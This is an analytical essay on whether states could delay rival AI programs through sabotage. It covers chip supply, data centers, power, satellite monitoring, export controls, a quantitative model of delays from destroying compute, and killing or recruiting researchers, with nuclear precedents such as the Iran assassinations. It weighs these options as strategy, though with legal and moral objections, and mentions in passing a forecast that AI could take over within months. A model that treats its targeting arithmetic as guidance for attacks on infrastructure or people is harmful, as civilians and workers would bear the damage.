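Nvidia ships far more computing power in a year than any single site holds. Epoch AI compares different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would deliver the same computing power. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia will ship an estimated 23 million in 2026. Colossus 2 therefore holds a little over three weeks of Nvidia's output, and the five largest sites together hold about eleven weeks. A developer that lost a site couldn't immediately buy three weeks of production, because other customers have already ordered it. But a government that considered the project vital could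 move that developer to the front of the queue.

The stock of AI chips is also young. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sales have grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If we ignore retired chips, those rates imply that 60 to 70 percent of the world's AI compute is less than a year old. Cutting off new chips would therefore leave a developer far behind within a year or two, but would make almost no difference within a month. If a government believes that a rival is weeks away from an intelligence recursion, which is where MAIM's proponents would draw the red line, cutting off new chips would come too late, and only an attack on the chips the rival already has would be worthwhile.

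In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that compute now has strategic importance similar to uranium's. They want governments to know where high-end chips are and to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. The comparison with uranium fails as a guide to sabotage in two ways.

Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium will be as useful in twenty years as it is now, so wrecking the centrifuges left much of the problem in place. AI chips, by contrast, lose their value within years. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites an estimate that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, partly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. A state that can't get new chips therefore falls behind even if nobody attacks the ones it has.

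Chips also have many lawful uses. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, and weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so possessing it is evidence of intent. But the same AI chips can train a dangerous model one month and answer a bank's customers the next. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A strike on a data center could therefore mainly hurt its owner and other tenants, while the developer rented capacity elsewhere.

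### Buildings, power and cooling

AI compute is much more concentrated by country than by site. Since 2022, about 72 percent of it has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public survey, covers 86 sites that held an estimated 44 percent of the world total in September 2026. More than half of all AI compute was at sites the survey didn't cover.

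The number of sites that matter depends on what the attacker wants to prevent. Only a few can host the largest training runs. But Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could complete 23 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A developer could therefore do one such run on a much smaller site or a small part of a large one, and an attacker would have far too many places to watch.

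Companies also build quickly. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, although GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give typical times from project approval to running chips:

| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
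| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

OpenAI got the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months. A company rebuilding on the same land might be faster, because it would already have permits and perhaps a working grid connection. This is a guess, since nobody has yet had to rebuild a frontier data center after an attack. The company would also need new chips, which together with other computing equipment make up most of a site's cost. Burying or dispersing the replacement would take longer.

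Power constrains AI developers in the United States. They wait a long time for grid connections, and manufacturers of generating and grid equipment have order backlogs. A site that needs a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can be built only where that much electricity is available. China has plenty of spare capacity because most of its newer coal plants run well under half the time. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centers if they had American hardware, more than double the projected American capacity. Even with China's less efficient chips, that supply would support as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of data centers running Nvidia chips. Power is therefore closer to a chokepoint for the United States than for China, while the opposite is true of chips.

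Cooling matters just as much to a running site, but much of the equipment is ordinary industrial plant made by companies outside the AI industry. Damage to a shared power supply would also affect homes and hospitals, so this layer has the worst ratio of civilian harm to effect on the program.

### What satellites show in China

Large data centers are hard to hide, and observers can learn a lot about them from their cooling equipment. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI sites in China. Its three zones contain nearly identical buildings, but one zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so they concluded that it probably doesn't house powerful AI chips. In the other zones, water vapor and the blur of moving fans indicated which buildings were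 running. They estimated each building's power capacity from its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside.

The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye put this at about 7 percent of Colossus 2, though it is closer to 5.5 percent on Epoch AI's newest figure for Colossus 2. Commercial images can locate a site and show whether it is operating, but the interval means that its true computing power could be less than half the estimate or almost 75 percent above it. The images also can't show what the chips are computing. Governments have better images and other sources, but they would still need to know which site hosts the project they fear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite monitoring as one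 way to verify future AI agreements.

Destroying even this campus would remove only about 4 percent of China's compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that each building on the campus has taken about two years to go from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, so the loss would last a while. But China has at least two other sites of similar size.

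### Export controls on the same chokepoints

Export controls restrict access to machines, advanced chips and memory, the layers that score best on the five-part test, without destroying anything. They are probably a large part of why Huawei's output is so far behind Nvidia's. Rhodium Group reports that American firms spent five times as much as Chinese firms on data center infrastructure in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. No proposed strike on a Chinese data center would have nearly that large an effect.

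However, China can get around the controls by smuggling chips, and Epoch AI notes that American rules mostly allow Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. Washington can also undo the controls' effect by allowing chip sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Nor has a shortage of computing power kept Chinese models far behind. Rhodium Group finds that Chinese developers narrowed the gap in model capability even as the gap in infrastructure grew, by improving their algorithms, evading the controls and training on the outputs of American models.

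Over a longer period, the controls may affect China somewhat as the Osirak raid affected Iraq, by convincing it that it must make everything itself. Foreign toolmakers still have about three quarters of the Chinese market. But since the second quarter of 2024, the leading five foreign toolmakers' sales in China have shrunk by about 3 percent a year, while those of China's top five have grown by 36 percent a year. A bombing campaign would presumably push China harder toward self-sufficiency. Unlike bombs, controls are adjustable, so governments can tighten them, loosen them or trade them away. On December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as poised between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly.

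China has chokepoints of its own, further down the supply chain. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials and controls about 79 percent of the production of germanium, which is needed for the enormous amounts of optical fiber in AI data centers. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China accounts for about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Rare-earth mining projects outside China take about eight years on average, so some of these materials do better on the five-part test than data centers do, and Beijing can withhold them just by refusing export licenses.

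Withholding them would also hurt China. *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Economics analysis which found that a slower American build-out could do China more economic harm than strategic good, because this year's boom in Chinese hardware exports depends on American data center construction. That would apply whether the slowdown came from American politics, Chinese export licenses or a missile strike.

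## How much delay could sabotage buy, and what would it be worth?

Sabotage is unlikely to end a large AI program, because a victim that lost some data centers would still have its researchers, its methods and probably a supply of new chips. A government considering sabotage should therefore ask how many months it would gain and what it could do with them.

### What the time is for

The most obvious use of delay is to catch up, since the attacker can keep working while the victim rebuilds. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney examines the MAIM argument as it applies to China sabotaging an American program, and counts sabotage as effective only if it causes a delay of at least six months.

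Delay also leaves time for diplomacy. In Delaney's version of a successful outcome, the United States and China negotiate a long joint slowdown. Using the delay to negotiate conflicts with using it to catch up. If China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate. Washington could accept a joint slowdown more easily if China offered to limit its own program, but China would then have to give up some of the advantage it had just gained.

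Another use for the delay is safety work, especially alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Extra months help only if somebody uses them to work on the problem. Alignment researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a developer that has just lost many of its chips may well cut the researchers' share first.

Finally, an attacker might hope to outlast a particular government. The next American president takes office in January 2029, more than two years from now, so a rival waiting for a change in Washington needs a delay of far more than six months.

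### An illustrative model

A simple calculation illustrates the possible delay, though it leaves out a great deal. Suppose that a country's AI compute doubles every T months and that an attack destroys a fraction f of it. How long does the country need to regain the compute it had before the attack?

The answer depends on what happens to the supply of new chips. Call the old level of compute 1. Without an attack, the country would have 2^(t/T) after t months, so new supply adds 2^(t/T) − 1 in that time. If the attack leaves this supply alone, the country recovers once the additions equal f, which takes

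T × log₂(1 + f) months.

Now suppose that growth falls in proportion to the loss, so that a country which loses half its chips also receives half as many new ones from then on. This could happen because the attack also hit factories, or because the owners had less income to reinvest. Compute after t months is then (1 − f) × 2^(t/T), and recovery takes

T × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months.

For T, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a recent figure: the computing power added worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months. That is a figure for new chips rather than for the total, but if additions keep doubling every nine months, the total will settle into the same rhythm. A separate estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, also works out at just under nine months. With T = 9, the results are:

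| Share of compute destroyed | Months to recover, new supply untouched | Months to recover, new supply cut in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 30 |

The two columns hardly differ for small attacks but differ greatly for large ones. If Chinese compute grows at the world rate, destroying the Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, which has about 4 percent of China's compute, would delay China by roughly two weeks in either case. Destroying every AI chip in the country would delay it by only nine months if new supply continues, because the factories would deliver as many chips again in one doubling time.

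To reach Delaney's bar of six months, an attacker would have to destroy about 59 percent of the rival's compute if supply continued, or 37 percent if supply fell too. Faster growth makes the task harder. With the seven-month doubling time that Emberson estimates for the period since 2022, every delay in the table would be 22 percent shorter. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. That is a doubling time of six months, which would shorten the delays by a third.

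### Why supply matters more than stock

The victim usually cares about reaching some future level of compute, perhaps enough to automate AI research, rather than regaining its old level. The attacker wants to know how much later the victim will reach that future level. The next table applies the same model to an attack that destroys half of the installed chips, one that permanently halves the supply of new chips, and one that does both.

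| Compute the project needs | Delay from losing half the installed chips | Delay from losing half the new supply | Delay from losing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 5.3 months | None | 9 months |
| Twice today's level | 2.9 months | 5.3 months | 9 months |
| Four times | 1.5 months | 7.3 months | 9 months |
| Sixteen times | 12 days | 8.6 months | 9 months |

The loss of installed chips matters less as the program grows, because the missing chips become a smaller share of the total, while a cut in supply matters more as time passes. So unless the victim is already close to its goal, an attacker gains more from reducing chip production than from wrecking data centers.

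Repeated strikes on data centers don't solve this problem, because the attacker would have to strike more and more often to hold the rival in place. Suppose the attacker destroys half of the rival's compute every time it returns to today's level. Because the factories keep expanding, the second strike would come 5.3 months after the first, the third 3.7 months after that, and the fourth only 2.9 months later.

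The chip factories in Taiwan and mainland China are the worst targets politically. Export controls reduce the chip supply without anyone bombing the factories.

### When would delay change who arrives first?

A delay changes which side finishes first only if it is longer than the attacker's lag. If China is seven months behind and its sabotage delays the United States by five months, the United States still finishes two months ahead and has a new grievance against China.

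Nobody outside the governments and companies involved knows how far China lags behind the United States. Open-weight models are a rough proxy for China's position, because the best of them are Chinese. The June edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. In the illustrative model, if new supply continued, China would have to destroy about 36 percent of American compute to overcome a four-month lag, or about 71 percent to overcome a seven-month lag. Proportional cuts to supply would lower those shares to about 27 and 42 percent.

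Both estimates of the lag are probably too short, since American developers have stronger unreleased models. A Chinese developer that matched American methods might still lack the chips to take full advantage of them. Delaney gives this as a reason to doubt that China could stay competitive even with the same models.

The value of sabotage also depends on the net delay. If an attack sets the victim back six months and the victim retaliates in kind, setting the attacker back four, the attacker has closed the gap by only two months. If the attacker is already ahead, sabotage can only lengthen its lead, which might still be useful if it wanted to use some of that lead to work on safety.

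### What the model leaves out

In the model, AI progress comes only from chips, but developers also find ways to do more with the chips they have. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running an AI model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and price competition rather than better algorithms. If, for illustration, better algorithms also doubled what each chip could do every nine months, every delay in the right-hand column of the first table would be half as long. A 90 percent loss would then cause a delay of 15 months rather than 30.

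That adjustment goes too far, though, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. An attack that interrupted those experiments would also slow algorithmic progress.

A bigger problem for the attacker is that the developer can reassign chips from inference to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between research and development and inference for its users. Such a developer could lose half its chips and continue its research at full strength, as long as the surviving chips suited the work and it was willing to stop serving customers. If it lost 90 percent, reassignment would return research to its old level after 4.4 months if chip supply were untouched, compared with 8.3 months without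 reassignment. If supply were cut in proportion, recovery would take 21 months instead of 30.

Shutting out customers would be very expensive. OpenAI has around a billion users, and their payments help it buy more chips. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Research itself also uses more and more inference, because OpenAI's researchers increasingly work through coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for them. By October, their use of these agents was doubling roughly every month. Still, a government that believed the country's survival depended on one AI project would probably accept angry customers. It could also requisition chips from cloud companies, since the leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute.

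Other factors that the model omits would lengthen the delay. The model assumes that there is somewhere to install new chips, but a large American site typically takes about two years from approval to operation. A developer that had lost its buildings or its power supply might receive new chips on schedule and be unable to use them. But it could reassign its surviving chips from customers to research much faster than it could build, so an attack on less than half of its compute would probably hurt its customers more than its research.

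### How fast is the race?

Judging what a month of delay is worth requires a forecast of AI progress. The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published one of the forecasts with the shortest timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI systems will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

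Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, a leading American developer, was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4 percent.

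Both the speed-up estimate and the forecasts are uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters have also erred in both directions within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was only about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, a figure later revised to 75 percent. They calculated that, at the slower pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

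Others who have read the same evidence expect a longer wait. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's report that range from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many skeptics think even Patel's date is too early.

The forecast an attacker believes affects what it should target. If the decisive milestone is nine months away, compute will have doubled once by then. Destroying half of a rival's installed chips today would delay the milestone by about three months, and halving its new supply would delay it by about five. If the milestone is three years away, compute will have doubled four times. Destroying the chips would then cause a delay of only 12 days, while halving the supply would cause one of more than eight months.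 An attacker who shares Patel's view therefore has almost no reason to bomb a data center now, while one who believes the AI Futures Project has more reason to and little time to try anything slower.

An attacker has a reason to wait, since a strike on data centers has the most effect just before the rival reaches its goal, whereas attacks on nuclear programs worked best early. But waiting requires good intelligence about the rival's progress, and an attacker that misjudged the date by a few months might strike too late. Waiting also means striking when the rival has the strongest reasons to continue.

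Faster progress also increases how much a delay holds back. If research runs at twice its old speed, a six-month delay holds back what used to be a year of progress, and a rival four months behind has more to make up than before. But diplomacy and elections take as long as they always did, so a joint slowdown that needs two years of talks would still need two years. Sabotage in a fast race is therefore most useful to a government that only wants to catch up. A government that wanted to negotiate would have to use the few months it gained on something quick, such as a temporary freeze. Lifland and colleagues propose a similar approach without sabotage, in which an industry-wide pause is followed by an international agreement.

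### What the victim might do next

A company that lost a site would usually want to rebuild it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. The estimate excludes the cost of replacing whatever the attacker destroyed, but it suggests that lost time alone wouldn't make such projects unprofitable.

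The more worrying possibility is that the victim's government takes over. Delaney expects Chinese sabotage would lead Washington to take a more active role in AI, and suggests American development might continue in hardened underground sites or spread over many locations. Iraq's covert nuclear program after 1981 is a discouraging precedent. A hidden AI program would also be harder for the attacker to watch and harder to include in an agreement, which would undermine one of the main uses of delay.

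Nationalization could even cancel the delay directly. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five largest American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI, the largest, used about 1.7 million. A government that merged them would have 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. If an attack had first destroyed half of everyone's chips, the merged project would still have about 75 percent more compute than OpenAI had before the attack. In practice, the companies use different kinds of chips and software, and forcing rival research teams together could waste months. But the margin is large enough that an attack could leave the leading project with more compute than before.

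A takeover might bring in more money too. In 2025, Epoch AI reported an estimate that an American project spending about as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program could carry out a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. There is less room for such a surge now. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, or about 2 percent of the country's output, and neither of those programs took as much as 1 percent at its peak. If a country's companies are already buying every chip they can get, more money may not let it go much faster.

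But even a modest acceleration could eventually erase the delay. Suppose an attack destroys 30 percent of a country's compute and cuts its new supply in proportion, which delays the country by 4.6 months in the model. If the country responds by shortening its doubling time from nine months to seven, it will be back on its original schedule after about 16 months and ahead of it from then on. The attack might be worthwhile if the decisive events came within the first year, but not if they came in 2030.

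## Would losing researchers stop an AI program?

An attacker that can't keep chips from a rival for long might try to take away its researchers instead. States have done this to nuclear programs, both by recruiting scientists and by killing them. The damage depends largely on how much of the program's know-how is tacit, because tacit knowledge leaves with the people who have it.

### Tacit knowledge in nuclear programs

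In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that weapons design depends on skills that the world could lose. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to partly reinvent it, even if they had the old documents.

MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprints the article, which draws partly on evidence from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of an atomic bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because practical jobs such as casting explosives without bubbles turned out to be so hard. The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories.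 They heard that a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but found that he couldn't.

The spread of the bomb provides a rougher test, since later programs could learn from earlier ones.

| Program | Approximate time to first test | Design help from an earlier program |
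|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 years (1942–45) | None |
| Soviet Union | 4 years (1945–49) | A detailed diagram and description, from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| United Kingdom | 5 years (1947–52) | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 5 years (1955–60) | None known |
| China | 9 years (1955–64) | Scraps of Soviet data |

The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. This suggests that weapons programs depend on experienced people as well as designs, though both countries also had to produce their own fissile material, and Britain had fewer resources. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China but still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted in the 1980s but remained short of skilled people.

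One objection to the interviews is that weapons designers who opposed a test ban had a motive to say that experience was essential. Most had also worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, and a cruder bomb may need less judgment. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they never had to build it, and most of the practical trouble had been in the building.

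Even if MacKenzie and Spinardi are entirely right, their argument is of little use to an attacker. They thought the skills might vanish if nobody practiced them for perhaps two generations. Senior designers taught the younger ones and reviewed their work, so if a few of the fifty had died, the others could have trained replacements.

Good management may matter more than any one scientist. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans writes that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects states began after 1970 failed, and he blames rulers in developing countries for undermining their scientists' professionalism. A review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) contrasts two of his cases. Yugoslavia's program was badly organized and lost scientists to the West, and when Tito ordered a bomb after India's 1974 test, his generals didn't deliver one. China's program succeeded under Nie Rongzhen, a gifted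 manager whom politicians mostly left alone.

A government that took over its AI companies to recover from sabotage might therefore gain chips but lose the researchers' goodwill. Hymans was writing about developing countries, though, and the Manhattan Project shows that a state can run a secret program well.

### The killings of Iranian scientists

During the Second World War, American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear the German physicist Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg was to shoot Heisenberg if the lecture suggested that Germany was close to a bomb. He decided not to, and Germany was far from having one. Iran is the only country where attackers have killed nuclear scientists repeatedly over many years.

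| Period | Deaths | Who they were | Assessed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to January 2012 | Four or five | Physicists, an electronics student and others linked to the program | No visible slowdown |
| November 2020 | One | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leader of the past weapons effort | Little effect on the program at the time |
| June 2025 | At least 14, perhaps 19 | Physicists, engineers, and specialists in explosives and materials | Disputed, from short-term disruption to a setback of years |

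The uncertainty in the first row concerns a physicist who died in 2007. The other deaths are clearer. Bombs killed two scientists in 2010, gunmen shot the student in 2011, and another bomb killed a man in January 2012, according to *Attempts to derail a country's nuclear programme by killing its scientists* (2012). Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. Iran kept installing centrifuges until an interim agreement in 2013. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a scientist who survived a bombing in 2010, became head of Iran's atomic energy organization a few months later. Israel killed him and others in 2025, according to Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*.

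Fakhrizadeh's death may have been counterproductive. An editor's note to Tobey (2020), in *Overview*, cites a *Washington Post* report that his death would have little effect on Iran's program at the time. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered higher enrichment and threatened to restrict inspections.

The 2025 killings differed from earlier ones because Israel killed many experienced people at once and publicly acknowledged it. On the second day of the war, the Israeli military named nine of them and called their deaths a significant blow, according to AFP's *Israel says strikes killed 9 Iran nuclear scientists. IAEA assessment continues* (2025). It later named eleven. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* adds deaths reported in the press, for a total of almost 20, and the Washington Free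 Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'* counts 19.

The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said the loss of the whole group of scientists had set Iran's program back "by quite a number of years". Analysts in the same story said that Iran had other scientists who could take over. The Institute for Science and International Security's first assessment after the strikes, *Post Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes*, described only short-term disruption. Zarka represented the country that carried out both the killings and the bombing, and nobody can separate the effects of the two.

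Still, Zarka's claim has some logic. Iran shrank and dispersed its organized weapons effort in 2003, so relatively few people would have had hands-on experience of it, and they were getting older. FDD's *The 9 Iranian Nuclear Scientists Israel Has Eliminated* (2025), from a Washington think tank that supported the strikes, describes their knowledge as critical. Killing most of them at once might remove the teachers before they had trained successors, whereas killing one every year or two did not. The killings would not affect Iran's uranium or its motive for building a bomb.

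Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, regarded attempts to kill scientists as "products of desperation", which a state makes when it sees no military or diplomatic way to meet a threat to its existence. That describes the wartime plan against Heisenberg fairly well, but not Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, when it was already using military force. Killing scientists may be turning from a last resort into an ordinary part of an air campaign.

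The legal objection is that scientists are usually civilians. In war, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and many lawyers doubt that laboratory work qualifies. In peacetime, human rights law forbids a state to kill people simply because their work may become dangerous. Zarka answered that Israel had chosen these people for their "active, personal involvement in building a nuclear weapon", according to the Bangladeshi agency UNB. But the attacks also killed many of their relatives. A strike on June 13 missed one scientist, Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, and killed his 17-year-old son. Israel killed Saber later that month.

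Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and the Iran scholar Abbas Milani had made a moral case against the killings years earlier. They pointed out in CISAC's *Hecker & Milani* that Iranian scientists had already faced intimidation and prison from their own government, and were now in danger merely for working in their field.

All of these objections apply more strongly to AI researchers, and Zarka's answer hardly works for them. Most work for companies in countries at peace, many are foreign citizens, and the systems they build have many ordinary uses. The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* does not include killing them.

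### How AI know-how spreads

Killing or luring away AI researchers would also do less damage than the nuclear analogy suggests, because many people have the important skills. Each leading developer employs at least hundreds of researchers, and several companies in the United States and China work at or near the frontier. New researchers probably learn faster than weapons designers did. A designer could check his judgment against only a few very expensive nuclear tests, while an AI researcher can run many small experiments before anyone commits to a large training run.

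AI researchers change employers in a way that bomb designers could not. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta hired a group of researchers away from its rivals, reportedly offering some of them pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Researchers who move take their tacit knowledge with them, so a skill that one developer loses is likely to survive elsewhere in the same country.

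Much of the explicit knowledge is also public. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. American companies now publish less about their best methods, but several Chinese developers release detailed technical reports with their open-weight models.

The companies do keep valuable secrets. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's assessment to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes a rival could use this information just by reading it. Information of that kind is explicit knowledge, which stays in the company's files when an employee leaves or dies.

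Rivals also reproduce methods quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, but four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a comparable model and described how it had trained it. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its models, so the work may not have been fully independent. Even so, DeepSeek was much faster than the Soviet Union, which took four years to build an atomic bomb despite having a diagram. Much of the help a rival gets comes from seeing that a method works. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise argue that Hiroshima showed every government that a bomb could be built.

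A few people may still matter greatly to the largest training runs. Few researchers have been responsible for one, and some problems appear only at full scale, where a bad decision can waste weeks on very expensive chips. Someone has to judge which of many promising small experiments will still work at a hundred times the size. The American designers said something similar about advanced weapons with little margin for error. If the comparison holds, losing people would hurt a leader, who is trying things for the first time, more than a follower who knows what has already worked. Meta's offers suggest that it, at least, believed some researchers had rare talent, and it was well informed.

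The best evidence against this view comes from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, chief technology officer and chief research officer all left within about five months in 2024. The company released its first reasoning models that year and is still among the leaders. Those departures were voluntary and spread out, which left time to hand over work. Suddenly losing a whole team would be worse, and no frontier developer has experienced that.

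### Recruitment, visas and travel bans

Hiring a rival's researchers is legal, and the recruiter gains the skills that the rival loses. Emigration hurt Yugoslavia's nuclear program without anyone attacking it. According to American press reports in 2007, a CIA program known as the Brain Drain encouraged Iranian nuclear experts to defect, but only a handful had done so.

Immigration policy can also work in the rival's favor. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 because American officials suspected him of communism. They kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he helped lead its missile program. Many Chinese-born researchers work in American AI today. Refusing them visas would stop some know-how from reaching China through returning employees, but it would also send skilled people to Chinese companies.

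China has tried to keep its own people from leaving. American news outlets reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or that Washington would detain them as bargaining chips. DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. Such rules make it harder for other countries to recruit these researchers, but they also cut researchers off from colleagues abroad and may persuade Chinese scientists already overseas to stay there. Hymans's work suggests that researchers who feel their government distrusts them may also do worse work.

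A company can raise salaries to keep its staff, so hiring away its researchers is unlikely by itself to stop a well-funded program. But recruitment can slow a particular team for some months, and it carries almost no risk of war.

### When AI does the research

AI agents now do some of the work that a departing researcher would leave undone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better.

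Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference systems. The first result is relevant to the argument that large training runs depend on a few experienced people, because monitoring runs is part of their job. But noticing that something looks wrong is probably easier than deciding whether to stop the run, and people still make that decision.

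OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, had described how people and agents divided the work. People set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed had needed at least one human intervention. The report also bears on tacit knowledge. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took these problems to their agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

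Generating ideas has been slower to automate. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

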